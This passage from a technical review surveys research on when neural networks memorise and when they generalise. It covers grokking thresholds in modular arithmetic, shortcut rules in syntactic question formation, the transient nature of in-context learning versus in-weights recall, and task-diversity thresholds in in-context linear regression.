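Some reported thresholds partly depend on how long the researchers trained their networks. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports that the time small networks take to grok modular arithmetic is proportional to the fraction of questions used for training, raised to the power −2.04. Doubling that fraction therefore makes grokking about four times faster, whereas doubling the network's width shortens the time by only about 17%. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) found no grokking when they trained on 25% of the questions or less, and at 20% they trained for 30,000 iterations. Varma and colleagues, however, saw similar networks learn the rule from 12% to 16% of the questions over millions of steps.

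Longer training does not always help, though. In a single run, *Too Big to Think* (2025) extended the training of a transformer on arithmetic to 1.5 million iterations. Accuracy on familiar kinds of problem levelled off near 98%, while accuracy on the held-out problems stayed at 0%.

Singh and colleagues also raise a difficulty for the efficiency account. They trained one network on addition with p = 113 until it grokked, then used distillation to teach a second network addition with p = 107, training it to match the first network's probabilities as well as the correct answers. The second network generalised from only 20% of the questions, even without weight decay, and its weights grew throughout. They conclude that neither weight decay nor shrinking weights can be the main cause of grokking.

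Varma and colleagues had already acknowledged that their explanation is incomplete, because grokking can happen without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent also favours efficient solutions in some other way, with weight decay adding to the effect. The distillation result is compatible with this, because a network with no penalty on its weights can keep increasing its confidence whichever solution it uses. The distillation result also shows that the number of examples is a poor measure of what a network can learn from them, since a teacher's probabilities carry information about all 107 possible answers rather than just the one given by a label.

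Two studies bear on whether the change is a true threshold. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, borrowed a test from physics. Unlike a merely steep curve, a real phase transition, such as freezing, becomes sharper in a predictable way as the system grows. They used p as the size of the system, and their data strongly favoured a transition over a smooth change, but the type of transition remains open. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) instead describes a race between memorising and generalising. In its experiments, small networks could learn the rule without any delay, even when they had room to memorise the whole dataset. A network that does this never switches, because it uses the rule from the start.

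Beyond the threshold, extra data usually speeds up generalisation. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, networks with plenty of examples generalised in about 500 steps instead of 3,500. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) examines whether this speed-up continues indefinitely and points to a "sweet spot" in algorithmic tasks.

### Looking for a critical size in language tasks

Zhu and colleagues asked whether language data have a critical size too. They defined it as the smallest number of training examples at which a network fits its training set almost perfectly and also reaches a chosen accuracy on new examples. Varma and colleagues defined it differently, as the size at which two solutions are equally efficient.

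Zhu and colleagues trained small transformers, with one layer in the main experiments, to judge whether reviews were positive. They used about 21,000 training examples from the film site IMDB and 352,000 from Yelp, and added 6,500 biomedical questions phrased as instructions. Since language models do not normally grok on such tasks, they slowed generalisation by making the starting weights ten times larger than usual and using weak weight decay.

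With these settings, a network trained on IMDB soon fitted nearly all its training reviews but performed at chance on new ones. After about 350,000 steps, its accuracy on new reviews jumped to about 87%. When Zhu and colleagues trained on larger shares of the data, final accuracy rose gradually from about 67% to 80% and more. On Yelp, using a tenth of the data instead of all of it lowered accuracy by only about five percentage points. The instruction task had a visible threshold, but accuracy fluctuated considerably. In further tests on IMDB, larger networks needed more data to generalise.

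These results support a gradual shift from memorising to generalising, but they are much weaker evidence for a critical size. Researchers choose the required accuracy, so almost any rising curve has a smallest n that reaches it. The five-point change on Yelp looks like an ordinary learning curve. There is also good reason to expect no sharp threshold, because no single rule decides whether a review is positive, and a network can learn many partial regularities that are each useful for some reviews. Varma and colleagues make the same point about realistic tasks in general, arguing that the sharp change in modular addition depends on there being nothing between memorising and the full rule.

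### Shortcuts that fit every example

A model that memorises its training examples fails on new ones of the same kind, so an ordinary test exposes it. A shortcut is a rule that works on new examples of the usual kind but fails on other data, so it is harder to detect. One example is the first-auxiliary rule for forming questions, which relies on word order. The competing main-clause rule relies on sentence structure.

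Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained transformers on 50,000 pairs of statements and questions that fit both rules, and on 50,000 statements that the models only had to copy. The models soon formed familiar kinds of questions perfectly. Much later, they began to follow the main-clause rule on sentences where the two rules give different questions, with an average accuracy of about 75%.

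Both rules were present inside the networks for most of the training. Ahuja and colleagues switched off selected attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between words, to see what the remaining heads could do. After 15,000 steps, one network followed the main-clause rule on 30% of separating sentences. With one set of heads switched off, it followed that rule on all of them, and with another set off, it followed the first-auxiliary rule on all of them. The part that used word order appeared after about 6,000 steps and the part that used structure after about 9,000. The researchers could still find both at the end of training, though which part governed the answers had changed along the way.

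Every question in the training data fits the first-auxiliary rule, so it is not obvious why the networks ever stop following it. The training task is part of the reason. Networks trained to predict every word of both sentences learned the main-clause rule far more reliably than networks trained only to produce the question. This may be because a rule based on word order is simple for one auxiliary but cumbersome for describing whole sentences.

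Ahuja and colleagues tested this idea on a related task, in which the verb must agree with its subject. They wrote several grammars that could generate the training sentences and calculated how well each one balanced simplicity against fit. The table gives the logarithm of each grammar's posterior probability, up to a constant, so the highest number in a column marks the most probable grammar.

| Grammar | 12 sentence types | 120 sentence types |
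|---|---|---|
| Any kind of word can follow any other | −172 | −2,355 |
| Based on sentence structure | −203 | −1,006 |
| Based on word order | −220 | −1,235 |
| A list of all the sentence types | −311 | −5,141 |

The crudest grammar scores best with 12 types, but with 120 its poor fit counts heavily against it and the structural grammar scores best. The complexity penalty for the list, which is a pure memoriser, rises from 281 to 4,567, while the structural grammar's rises only from 169 to 367. Modular addition shows the same pattern. The word-order grammar fits the 120 types slightly better than the structural one but needs many more rules.

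The transformers' behaviour matched the calculation. Ahuja and colleagues trained them on 50,000 sentences, made up of either 12 or 120 types. Those that saw 120 types followed sentence structure almost perfectly, and those that saw 12 had no preference. Since the number of sentences was the same, their variety made the difference. However, the comparison covers only two datasets, and the one with 120 types also contained more complicated sentences. Ahuja and colleagues claim only a correlation between the calculation and what the networks learn.

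### More of the same, or something different

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) identified centre-embedded sentences, in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, as the kind that matters for the question task. One example is "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". To predict "does" correctly, a network has to keep track of "unicorn" across the clause, whereas in sentences without such clauses the neighbouring words are usually enough.

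Qin and colleagues kept the questions the same, varied the statements to be copied, and trained 50 networks on each version. None of the 50 networks learned the main-clause rule when no copied statement had centre embedding, but most did when every copied statement had it. All the networks were perfect on familiar questions. The copied statements never contradict the first-auxiliary rule, because copying doesn't involve moving an auxiliary. They favour the main-clause rule indirectly, by making sentence structure useful for copying.

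Qin and colleagues trained networks on 50,000 questions and 50,000 centre-embedded statements each time, varying the number of distinct sentence structures among the statements. With fewer than five structures, the networks applied the main-clause rule to structures they had seen and failed on others. With between five and 20, their answers to sentences where the main-clause and first-auxiliary rules give different answers swung back and forth during training. With 50 or more, they settled reliably on the main-clause rule. Further copies of the same structures with different words did not have this effect. Variety does not always favour the better rule, however. When 99% of the statements lacked centre embedding, more variety in the remaining 1% made the networks settle on the first-auxiliary rule.

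Whether more data removes a shortcut thus depends on how well the shortcut fits the training data and how complex it is. More of the same data will count against a shortcut that makes mistakes on some of the training examples, or that needs an extra exception for each new kind of example, as the word-order grammar does. If the shortcut is simple and never wrong on the training data, like Equal-Count in the bracket task, removing it takes different data, which must either include examples on which the shortcut fails or make the competing rule useful for something else.

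Adding examples on which the shortcut fails is a very effective way to stop a model from using it. Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 such examples to the 100,000 in the question task. The networks learned the main-clause rule within a few thousand steps, and a search through 128 settings found no part of the network that followed the first-auxiliary rule. When the added examples favoured the first-auxiliary rule instead, the part of the network that used sentence structure never formed.

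How many such examples a model needs depends on its earlier training. In *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the published model, which was trained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each model to sort sentences into two groups that differed in two ways. In one task, every sentence in the first group had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also had "the" before "a". Test sentences with only one of the two features showed which one the model had used.

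Most of the models could recognise both kinds of feature when a task required it. When either feature would work, the models with less pretraining tended to use the superficial one. This tendency was strongest for capital letters and weaker for word order or the presence of a particular word, but most models used the grammatical feature over sentence length. Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a small part of the fine-tuning data with sentences on which the superficial feature gave the wrong answer. The model pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the grammatical feature when these sentences made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the data. Models pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and 1% was not enough for the model pretrained on 1 million. The published model sometimes used the grammatical feature without any such sentences, and in one task it needed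 only ten out of 10,000 to do so.

More pretraining data therefore made the shortcut easier to remove, even though the amount of task data stayed the same. The comparison with the published model is less certain than the others, because that model was also trained on different texts and was larger than some of the rest. Warstadt and colleagues note that RoBERTa, despite its preference for grammar in these artificial tasks, still relied on shortcuts in language inference, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. A model might wrongly infer "The judge slept" from "The lawyer near the judge slept" because the longer sentence contains every word of the shorter one. Earlier studies had found that a few counterexamples reduced some of these errors too.

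### When harder examples encourage a heuristic

Adding examples can also make a model more likely to use a shortcut. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained transformers to predict which points in a network are connected by a path. Their two-layer models were almost perfect on random networks of 20 points, but got almost every case wrong when the 20 points formed two separate chains of ten.

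The model was large enough to handle the chains. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can find every connection of up to 3^L links but cannot reliably find longer ones. Two layers can therefore handle nine links, which is exactly the length of a ten-point chain. The problem came from training examples with longer paths. A model that correctly follows links for nine steps will miss these connections, and training penalises it for missing them. It can reduce the penalty by guessing that two points are connected if both have many links, which is usually right in random networks but fails on the chains.

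The proof, which assumes that the model treats all points alike, shows that training strengthens the path-following method if most examples are within the model's reach, and the guess if too many are beyond it. When Ye and colleagues removed the examples that were too hard, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned to follow paths. More data from the original mixture would have kept the same proportion of examples that were too hard. The original examples might all be within a deeper model's reach and favour the path-following method, so one dataset can strengthen the guess in one model and path-following in another.

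Starting with easy examples does not always work, though. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studied models that track how a few objects are rearranged over a long series of moves. Some models learned a method that carried over from 25 moves to 50. Others learned a method that began with a simpler property of the sequence and did not carry over. The researchers expected training on short sequences first to favour the more general method, since the simpler property should be less useful there. This training had no obvious effect, and the models had settled on one method or the other early in training.

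### Large models and a single pass through the data

Most of these networks were tiny and were trained on the same examples many times, and the efficiency account relies heavily on weight decay. Large language models are trained on most of their pretraining text about once. The results may therefore be weak evidence about large language models.

The doubt is largely justified for memorising. Storing the answer to an example helps only if the example appears again. Examples usually don't repeat in a single pass through the data, so a model gains little by memorising them, whatever the weight decay. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) adds that a model's loss on a text may level off before it trains on that text, so the usual comparison between training and test accuracy no longer separates memorising from generalising. The critical dataset size matters most where developers repeat a small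 dataset many times, as they may in fine-tuning. The ungrokking experiment tested this kind of training, but only on one task and in single-layer networks.

Large models can also stop memorising because they run out of room. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of transformers with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights. They first used random strings, which contain no pattern, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. They then used ordinary text and measured how much information a model stored about its particular training examples, beyond what a much better-trained model would capture about any such text. This quantity grew with the dataset until the model was full, then declined as more data was added and the model began to rely on general patterns.

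This is also an effect of n, and it does not depend on the efficiency account. Current models appear to be far past the threshold. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of that. Even if the text could be compressed to a tenth of its size, the model could hold only about 0.5% of it word for word. It can still memorise selected passages, and a model can generalise before its memory is full, as happened with the small networks that learned modular addition without delay.

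The results on shortcuts carry over more easily. If a shortcut gives the right answer on every example of a certain kind, new examples of that kind provide no training signal against it, whether the model sees each one once or twenty times. But a large and varied body of text can make the competing rule useful for other purposes. *Coloring the Blank Slate* (2022) found that pretrained language models follow sentence structure when they form questions. The researchers searched the pretraining text of one of these models for statements followed by the matching question, and every pair they found was consistent with the shortcut of moving the first auxiliary.

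## Learning from the prompt and recalling from training

In modular addition, more data moves a network from stored answers to a general rule. In other cases, longer training can replace a general method with stored answers. The best-studied case involves two ways of answering a prompt that contains examples. In-context learning works out the answer from those examples, with no change to the weights. In-weights learning, or recall, uses associations that training has stored in the weights and ignores the examples. In-context learning is more general because it also works for items that were not in the training data, yet in several experiments it appears first and then gives way to recall.

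### A task with two ways to the answer

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) built a task that a network can solve by either method. They used Omniglot, which has 20 drawings of each of 1,623 handwritten characters, and gave every character a fixed number as its label. Each prompt shows eight labeled drawings and then a ninth, which the network must label. In "bursty" prompts, three of the eight drawings show the same character as the ninth. The network can find those three and copy their label, or recall the label from training.

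Two tests measure the methods separately. In one, the prompt shows two characters that were absent from training, labelled 0 and 1 at random, so recall doesn't help and guessing is right 50% of the time. In the other, none of the first eight drawings shows the same character as the ninth, so the network has to recall the label from training, and guessing is right about once in 1,600 attempts.

The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on different mixtures. As the share of bursty prompts rose, in-context learning improved and recall got worse. Raising the number of characters (M) from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, and adding rotated and mirrored drawings, which brought M to 12,800, strengthened it further. This is partly because each character appears less often when there are more of them, but even after the same number of appearances per character, the network with 1,600 characters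 was much slower to learn their labels.

In most of these experiments, a network used one method at the expense of the other. It used both when some characters were much more common than others. Chan and colleagues (2022) made the frequency of the x-th most common character proportional to 1/x^α. With α = 0, all characters are equally common, and the network learned only to use the prompt. With α = 1, it recalled the labels of the ten most common characters and used the prompt for new ones. A steeper skew weakened in-context learning. Word frequencies in natural languages follow the same pattern with α close to 1, which may help explain why language models can use both methods.

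### In-context learning fades

Chan and colleagues stopped after 500,000 training steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues trained for up to 50 million in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023). Their standard network also had 12 layers, represented each item in the prompt by 64 numbers, and trained on 1,600 characters. In-context learning peaked after more than 500,000 steps, then gradually disappeared while recall slowly improved. The training loss kept falling throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed the change.

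In the 2022 study, in-context learning also faded somewhat, but only when some of the training prompts did not contain the answer. A network needs recall to answer such prompts, so a shift towards recall is unsurprising. In the 2023 experiment, every prompt was bursty and could be answered by in-context learning alone.

Whether this is an effect of n or t depends on what counts as an example. The drawings can form so many different prompts that the network almost never saw the same one twice. It saw 32 prompts per step and up to 1.6 billion in total, so the number of distinct prompts grew in proportion to t. The number of distinct drawings stayed at 32,000, and in the longest runs each drawing was the question about 50,000 times. The experiment shows what happens with longer training, but it cannot separate the effect of training time from the effect of more distinct prompts.

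Singh and colleagues (2023) then looked for anything that would delay the fading:

- Depth had no consistent effect, while wider networks reached a higher peak and lost in-context learning more slowly.
- More characters also slowed the fading. With 256,000 drawings in total, 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each preserved in-context learning better than 1,600 characters with 160 each. This comparison holds n fixed, so the difference comes from M and the variety within each character.
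- A skew of α = 1 delayed both the peak and the decline. With α = 2, in-context learning never appeared.
- A moderate penalty on the squared weights seemed to stop the fading for as long as the runs lasted, and recall faded instead. A stronger penalty brought the fading back and left recall poor too.

The effect of the penalty fits Varma and colleagues' efficiency account of grokking. In-context learning appears to need smaller weights than recall here, because recall has to store a label for every character.

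In-context learning also faded when the researchers replaced the drawings with numerical representations of words from LLaMA, a family of language models. It never appeared for some starting weights, but whenever it did, it faded sooner than with drawings.

### The flipped-label test

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the effect in a network small enough to analyze part by part. It has two layers of eight attention heads each and none of the other processing layers transformers usually have. They trained it on 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each. Each prompt has only two labelled drawings followed by the question, and one of the two always shows the same character as the question.

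Suppose that in training, character X always has label 24, Y has 25 and Z has 26. The next table shows the answer each method would give when the question is a drawing of X.

| Prompt | In-context learning | Pure recall | Recall limited to labels in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training: X 24, Y 25 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Labels flipped: X 25, Y 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| Right label on the wrong drawing: Z 24, Y 25 | a guess | 24 | 24 |
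| Right label absent: Y 25, Z 26 | a guess | 24 | a guess |

The flipped prompt shows which method the network uses when it could use either. The researchers score it by how often the network picks the label that the prompt gives for the character it is asked about. A score of 100% means the network uses in-context learning, and 0% means it uses recall.

Both methods were present from about 3 million to 20 million prompts. At first the network followed the flipped labels in most cases, but that share gradually fell below 50% and eventually reached zero. Each character had been the question about 230 times by 3 million prompts and about 1,560 times by 20 million.

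The network ended up with a hybrid strategy, not pure recall. It recalls which label belongs to a character but can only pick that label out from those in the prompt. When the right label was in the prompt but attached to the wrong drawing, the trained network chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time. When the right label was absent, the network found it in only 0.08% of cases, even after much longer training. Guessing among all 12,800 labels would be right 0.008% of the time. The hybrid is enough for the training task because the right label is always in the prompt.

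The recall test that Singh and colleagues (2023) used to measure the switch largely failed to detect this hybrid because it left the right label out of the prompt. In a side experiment, they put the label back, attached to a random drawing, and the rise of recall became visible earlier.

### How the two methods share parts

In-context learning needs both layers of the small network. The first-layer heads copy information about each drawing to the position of the label that follows it. The second-layer heads use this information to find the label whose drawing resembles the question and copy that label to the output. In the hybrid, the first-layer heads at each label attend to the label itself instead of the drawing before it. The second-layer heads then match the question directly to the label it had in training and again copy that label.

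The switch takes place almost entirely in the first layer. Singh and colleagues (2025) showed this by combining parts of the network from different points in the same training run. When they gave earlier versions of the network the second layer from the end of training, the behaviour hardly changed, except at the very start of training. When they fixed the first layer at a particular point and let the second layer develop as usual, the behaviour stayed as it had been at that point.

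Because the methods share the second layer, learning one can speed up learning the other. The researchers trained a network on prompts with new random labels each time, which only in-context learning can solve. The network made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up using the hybrid. That layer might have retained something from earlier in-context learning, so they repeated the test with networks trained only on prompts that require the hybrid. Second layers taken after roughly 10 million to 32 million prompts made in-context learning possible, but earlier and later ones did not.

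Timing also matters in ordinary training. Networks that had partly learned the hybrid developed in-context learning for a while after moving to the usual prompts, but networks that had fully learned the hybrid never did. In-context learning therefore emerges partly because the network is already learning the hybrid, provided that the hybrid develops slowly enough.

A small mathematical model captures this combination of help and competition. Four lists of numbers, a, b, c and d, stand for parts of the network. In-context learning needs a, b and c to reach certain values, and the hybrid needs d, b and c to do so. Write E₁ and E₂ for their errors. Gradient descent then lowers

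(E₁ + μ) · E₂ + α|a|²|d|²,

where α here measures the strength of the competition. The last term makes it costly to keep both a and d. Since d is longer than a, the hybrid takes more time to learn. If μ is positive, perfect in-context learning still leaves some loss, and the only way to reach zero is to complete the hybrid and give up a. In simulations, in-context learning then appeared first and faded later. With μ = 0 it appeared first and stayed.

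This suggested a way to prevent the switch. Two drawings of the same character usually differ, so matching them is never quite as reliable as matching a drawing to a fixed label. To remove this disadvantage, the researchers used the same drawing in the example and the question, and in-context learning persisted. They also saw no decline in a 12-layer network, but this is weaker evidence because in-context learning had not completely faded in the comparison run.

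The change did not alter M or the number of drawings, and the networks still trained for a long time. Longer training therefore leads to recall only if recall still has some advantage. Likewise, the free-energy formula comes to favour a more complex solution only if that solution has lower loss.

### Speed, capacity and accuracy

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, tested whether networks use the prompt when they have too many labels to store. They trained a small transformer on M random items, each with one of two labels. Networks relied on recall when M was well below 10,000 and on in-context learning when it was well above. Capacity could not explain this threshold, because the part of the network that stores labels could memorise every dataset they tried, up to 50,000 items.

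They explain this as a race between in-context learning and memorisation. In their equations, in-context learning develops at a speed proportional to the probability that the recall part still assigns to wrong labels. If the network memorises everything first, no errors remain to drive in-context learning. If in-context learning comes first, it removes most of the errors, and memorisation becomes very slow. The time needed to memorise grew roughly as M^0.7, so doubling M made it about 1.6 times longer.

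The account also predicted that the time needed to acquire in-context learning would be proportional to the number of examples in the prompt, and that the threshold in M would therefore grow as that number raised to the power 1/0.7, or 1.43. The measured power was 1.41. Among about 250 networks near the threshold that differed only in their seed, some acquired in-context learning fairly early, and the rest did not acquire it in 450,000 steps.

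Nguyen and Reddy saw in-context learning fade only when they penalised the attention weights more heavily than the other weights, whereas Singh and colleagues saw it fade in 2023 with no penalty. The difference may come from the prompts. Nguyen and Reddy always included an exact copy of the item the model was asked about, the condition under which in-context learning persisted in the 2025 experiments.

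Capacity can still matter at larger M. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from one of M tables that give the probability of each next symbol given the current one. A network can estimate these probabilities from the prompt, which works for any table, or it can recognise which of the M training tables produced the prompt and recall that table's entries. Recognition needs a shorter prompt to predict well, so it achieves a lower training loss.

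Networks trained on fewer than about 94 tables learned to recognise them without ever using the fully general method. With between 94 and roughly 7,000 tables, networks learned the general method first and later switched to recognition, after a delay that grew steeply with the number of tables. Above 7,000, the general method appears to last.

Learning speed determines the lower threshold. Slowing the learning of the general method, without changing what the network could compute, roughly doubled the threshold. Making memorising easier, by telling the network which table was in use, raised it tenfold. The upper threshold seems to depend on how many tables the network can store and retrieve. Its value is less certain, because a finite run cannot rule out a later switch. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation from the lengthening delay, and a second method gave about 5,000.

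### When the number of examples changes alone

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, explain the switch by how accurate each method is on new data. Their theoretical model has one part that recalls and another that reads the prompt, and for each input it learns to rely on the part that makes smaller errors. Recall improves as examples accumulate. With C possible labels and k examples of a given input, its loss exceeds the best possible value by about

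((C − 1)/2) · (log k)/k.

For ten labels, this is 0.21 after 100 examples and 0.03 after 1,000. The expression is the complexity term of the free-energy formula divided by the number of examples, with λ set to its classical value, which here is (C − 1)/2. The error from reading the prompt does not shrink in the same way, because the model always gives some attention to irrelevant examples in the prompt. Recall therefore becomes more accurate than reading the prompt once the model has seen an input often enough, which happens sooner for common inputs than for rare ones.

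Their experiments give the clearest evidence on the effect of n. They trained two-layer transformers on datasets of 64 to about a million prompts, always for 50,000 steps. As n grew, the networks stopped using the prompt, first for common classes and then, at larger n, for rare ones. At intermediate n, the same network recalled common classes and used the prompt for rare ones. In-context learning on rare characters also gave way to recall when they trained on Omniglot drawings, with n rising from 10,000 to a million and 100,000 steps for every dataset. Since t was fixed in each experiment, longer training cannot explain these results.

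More data did not always produce a switch. When the researchers made the inputs noisier, recall remained less accurate than reading the prompt, and in-context learning persisted at every n they tried. With 95 rare classes instead of five, it persisted to a larger n but eventually faded.

Recall had a slight advantage here, because only recall could answer the one prompt in ten that contained no example of the right class. Chan and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that their theory does not resolve the case Singh and colleagues (2023) studied, where both methods can solve every training prompt. The 2025 work partly fills this gap by identifying the small advantage that recall still has in that case.

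These explanations are largely compatible. The relative speed of learning determines which method appears first, and the remaining difference in loss determines whether it lasts. Shared parts explain why the small network developed in-context learning at all, even though the network learned slowly when that was the only method available.

### Evidence from language models

Chan and colleagues (2024) also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion weights, on eight questions about where people live, with answers such as that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. Before fine-tuning, when a prompt said that the person lived in an invented city called Kjheergg, the model always answered Kjheergg. Afterwards it sometimes gave the memorised city instead, and even when it did not, the memorised answer had become more probable. A very small amount of new data can therefore make recall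 override the prompt in a real language model. However, the fine-tuning questions gave no answer in the prompt and so rewarded only recall, which means the result does not show that ordinary pretraining has the same effect.

There is some evidence of fading during pretraining. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, studied saved copies of the MultiBERTs, a set of language models that share BERT's design but differ in their random seeds. They trained simple classifiers to tell nouns from adjectives using a model's internal activity, and tested them on sentences such as "The dog is happy". When they replaced the noun and adjective with random numbers, only their positions in the sentence could reveal which was which. Accuracy on these sentences rose early in pretraining and then fell to chance.

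They also swapped words to make "The happy is dog", where a word's position conflicts with its usual class. As pretraining continued, the internal activity increasingly reflected the usual class. In ordinary sentences, the benefit of context over the stored representation of the word itself also shrank, and it shrank faster for common words. This is consistent with recall taking over sooner where there are many examples.

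The swapped sentences are better evidence of a switch than the random ones. A random word has no stored class that could compete with its position, so accuracy may fall only because the model can no longer handle input so unlike its trained vocabulary. Both tests measure the model's internal activity rather than its answers. Both also follow models through pretraining, so they show an effect of t but cannot isolate n. Anand and colleagues report that the ability to handle random words also faded in the 1.4-billion-weight version of Pythia.

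Their remedy is to make stored word information unreliable during training. In a small artificial language task, they reset the representations of all words to random values every 1,000 steps. This preserved the ability to handle unseen words, but the network could no longer store useful facts about common ones. When they stopped the resets early in training, the network recalled what it had learned about common words and used context for rare or unseen ones. The weight penalty that had preserved in-context learning in the 2023 study did not preserve this ability.

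A version for pretrained models replaces about 10% of the words in each batch with random representations and restores the original vocabulary after every update. After 2,000 updates, GPT-2 large, a language model from 2019, became much better at simple logical arguments that contained an unseen word. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text brought no such improvement.

These experiments are a better guide to what to test in larger models than to how those models will behave. Singh and colleagues (2023) point out that language has the many rare items and skewed frequencies that delay the fading of in-context learning, which might explain why nobody had then documented it in large language models. They warn that fading could still appear as developers train small models for longer to make them cheaper to use, and they recommend testing in-context learning throughout training. The flipped-label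 results suggest that these tests should include prompts that contradict what the model learned in training, because ordinary prompts can fail to reveal a switch.

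## How task variety and length of training pull in opposite directions

In the image-labelling experiments, in-context learning faded as training went on, but more slowly when there were more characters. Researchers have measured both effects more precisely in a simpler task, where a network fits a line to points in the prompt. There, they can write the best possible version of each competing solution as a formula and compare it with the network's answers.

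### Fitting a line from the prompt

In the simplest version, every prompt contains noisy points from one line through the origin, and the network must predict the height of the next point. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used inputs of eight numbers instead of one, so each "line" has eight slopes, which together define a task. Before training, they drew a fixed set of M tasks at random. Every training prompt combined one of these tasks with up to 16 newly drawn points, so prompts never repeated.

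The memorising predictor averages the M known tasks. It weights each task in proportion to exp(−S/2σ²), where S is the task's total squared error on the points so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. No other method has a lower expected loss on the training tasks. The general predictor is ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line that pulls the slope slightly towards zero. It doesn't use the known tasks, so it works equally well on new ones. With a single slope, its estimate is Σxy/(Σx² + σ²).

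Suppose the only known lines have slopes 1 and −1, and σ² is 0.25. The next table shows the slope each predictor would estimate.

| Points in the prompt | Memorising predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| One point from the known line of slope 1: x = 1, y = 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One point from a new line of slope 0.5: x = 1, y = 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Ten such points from the new line | 1.00 | 0.49 |

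The memorising predictor identifies a known line from a single point. On a new line, it wrongly assigns more and more probability to the nearest known one. As the number of training tasks, M, grows, those tasks cover more of the possibilities and the two predictors give increasingly similar answers. For any finite M, though, the memorising predictor keeps some advantage on the training tasks.

### A threshold in the number of tasks

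Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million prompts for each of many values of M, the number of training tasks. Up to about 64 tasks, the transformer's error matched the memorising predictor's. As M grew further, the transformer moved towards ridge regression much faster than the memorising predictor does. It therefore did better on new tasks than the memorising predictor, which training rewards, and slightly worse on the tasks it was trained on.

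They then kept the number of tasks, M, fixed and increased the number of prompts. More prompts moved the network's answers away from ridge regression with 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, but closer to it with 32,768 or more. The value of M at which the effect reverses is called the diversity threshold. Below it, a larger dataset makes the network worse at new tasks unless the dataset also becomes more varied.

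This experiment also separates the effects of n and t. Doubling the prompts per step raises n but not t, while doubling the steps raises both. The two changes had very similar effects and gave the same threshold, so the number of distinct prompts appears to matter more than the number of updates.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether a network above the threshold simply has a blurred memory of its tasks. They built a memorising predictor that treats each training task as the centre of a cloud of similar ones, and chose the cloud width that gave the best results on new tasks. The network still outperformed it. A shortage of prompts per task does not explain why the network failed to memorise either. With 32,768 tasks, the network was trained on about 3,900 prompts for each one, and adding more did not make it memorise.

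The threshold depends on the network and the task as well as the data. It roughly doubled each time the number of slopes doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. Weight decay lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat. A four-layer network had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making that network wider or deeper raised it.

### General first, specialised later

Below the threshold, a network can first learn the general solution and then switch to the specialised one. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked this switch in two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained one network for each value of M, all from the same starting weights, for 150,000 steps.

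| Number of tasks (M) | Course of training | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Approaches ridge regression, then memorises | 2,570 |
| 64 | Approaches ridge regression, then memorises | 9,200 |
| 128 | Approaches ridge regression, then memorises | 14,700 |
| 256 | Approaches ridge regression, then moves part of the way back | 29,700 |
| 362 or more | Approaches ridge regression and stays there | 28,300 or later |

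With only a few tasks, the networks went almost directly to the memorising solution. As the number of tasks, M, increased towards the threshold, their paths bent further towards ridge regression. The researchers also summarised the networks' changing answers with a method that finds the main directions of variation without using either predictor. One of these directions matched the difference between memorising and ridge regression.

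Carroll and colleagues explain this with the free-energy trade-off between loss and complexity. When the number of tasks, M, is small, memorising them is both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so nothing favours ridge regression. Each further task gives the memorising solution more to store but doesn't make ridge regression more complex. At intermediate M, ridge regression is simpler and memorising is more accurate, so the network should learn ridge regression first and switch to memorising later. At high M, memorising is much more complex than ridge regression and only very slightly more accurate.

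The measurements partly support this. Among networks that had memorised by the end of training, the estimated local learning coefficient rose with M. It overtook ridge regression's coefficient at about the value of M where networks began to pass through the general solution. Beyond 32 tasks, it stopped rising even though there was more to store, perhaps because those networks only approximated the memorising predictor. Within single runs, the coefficient jumped near the turning point for some of the smaller intermediate values of M. For the larger intermediate values, the jump was weak or absent, and a general decline late in training may have hidden it.

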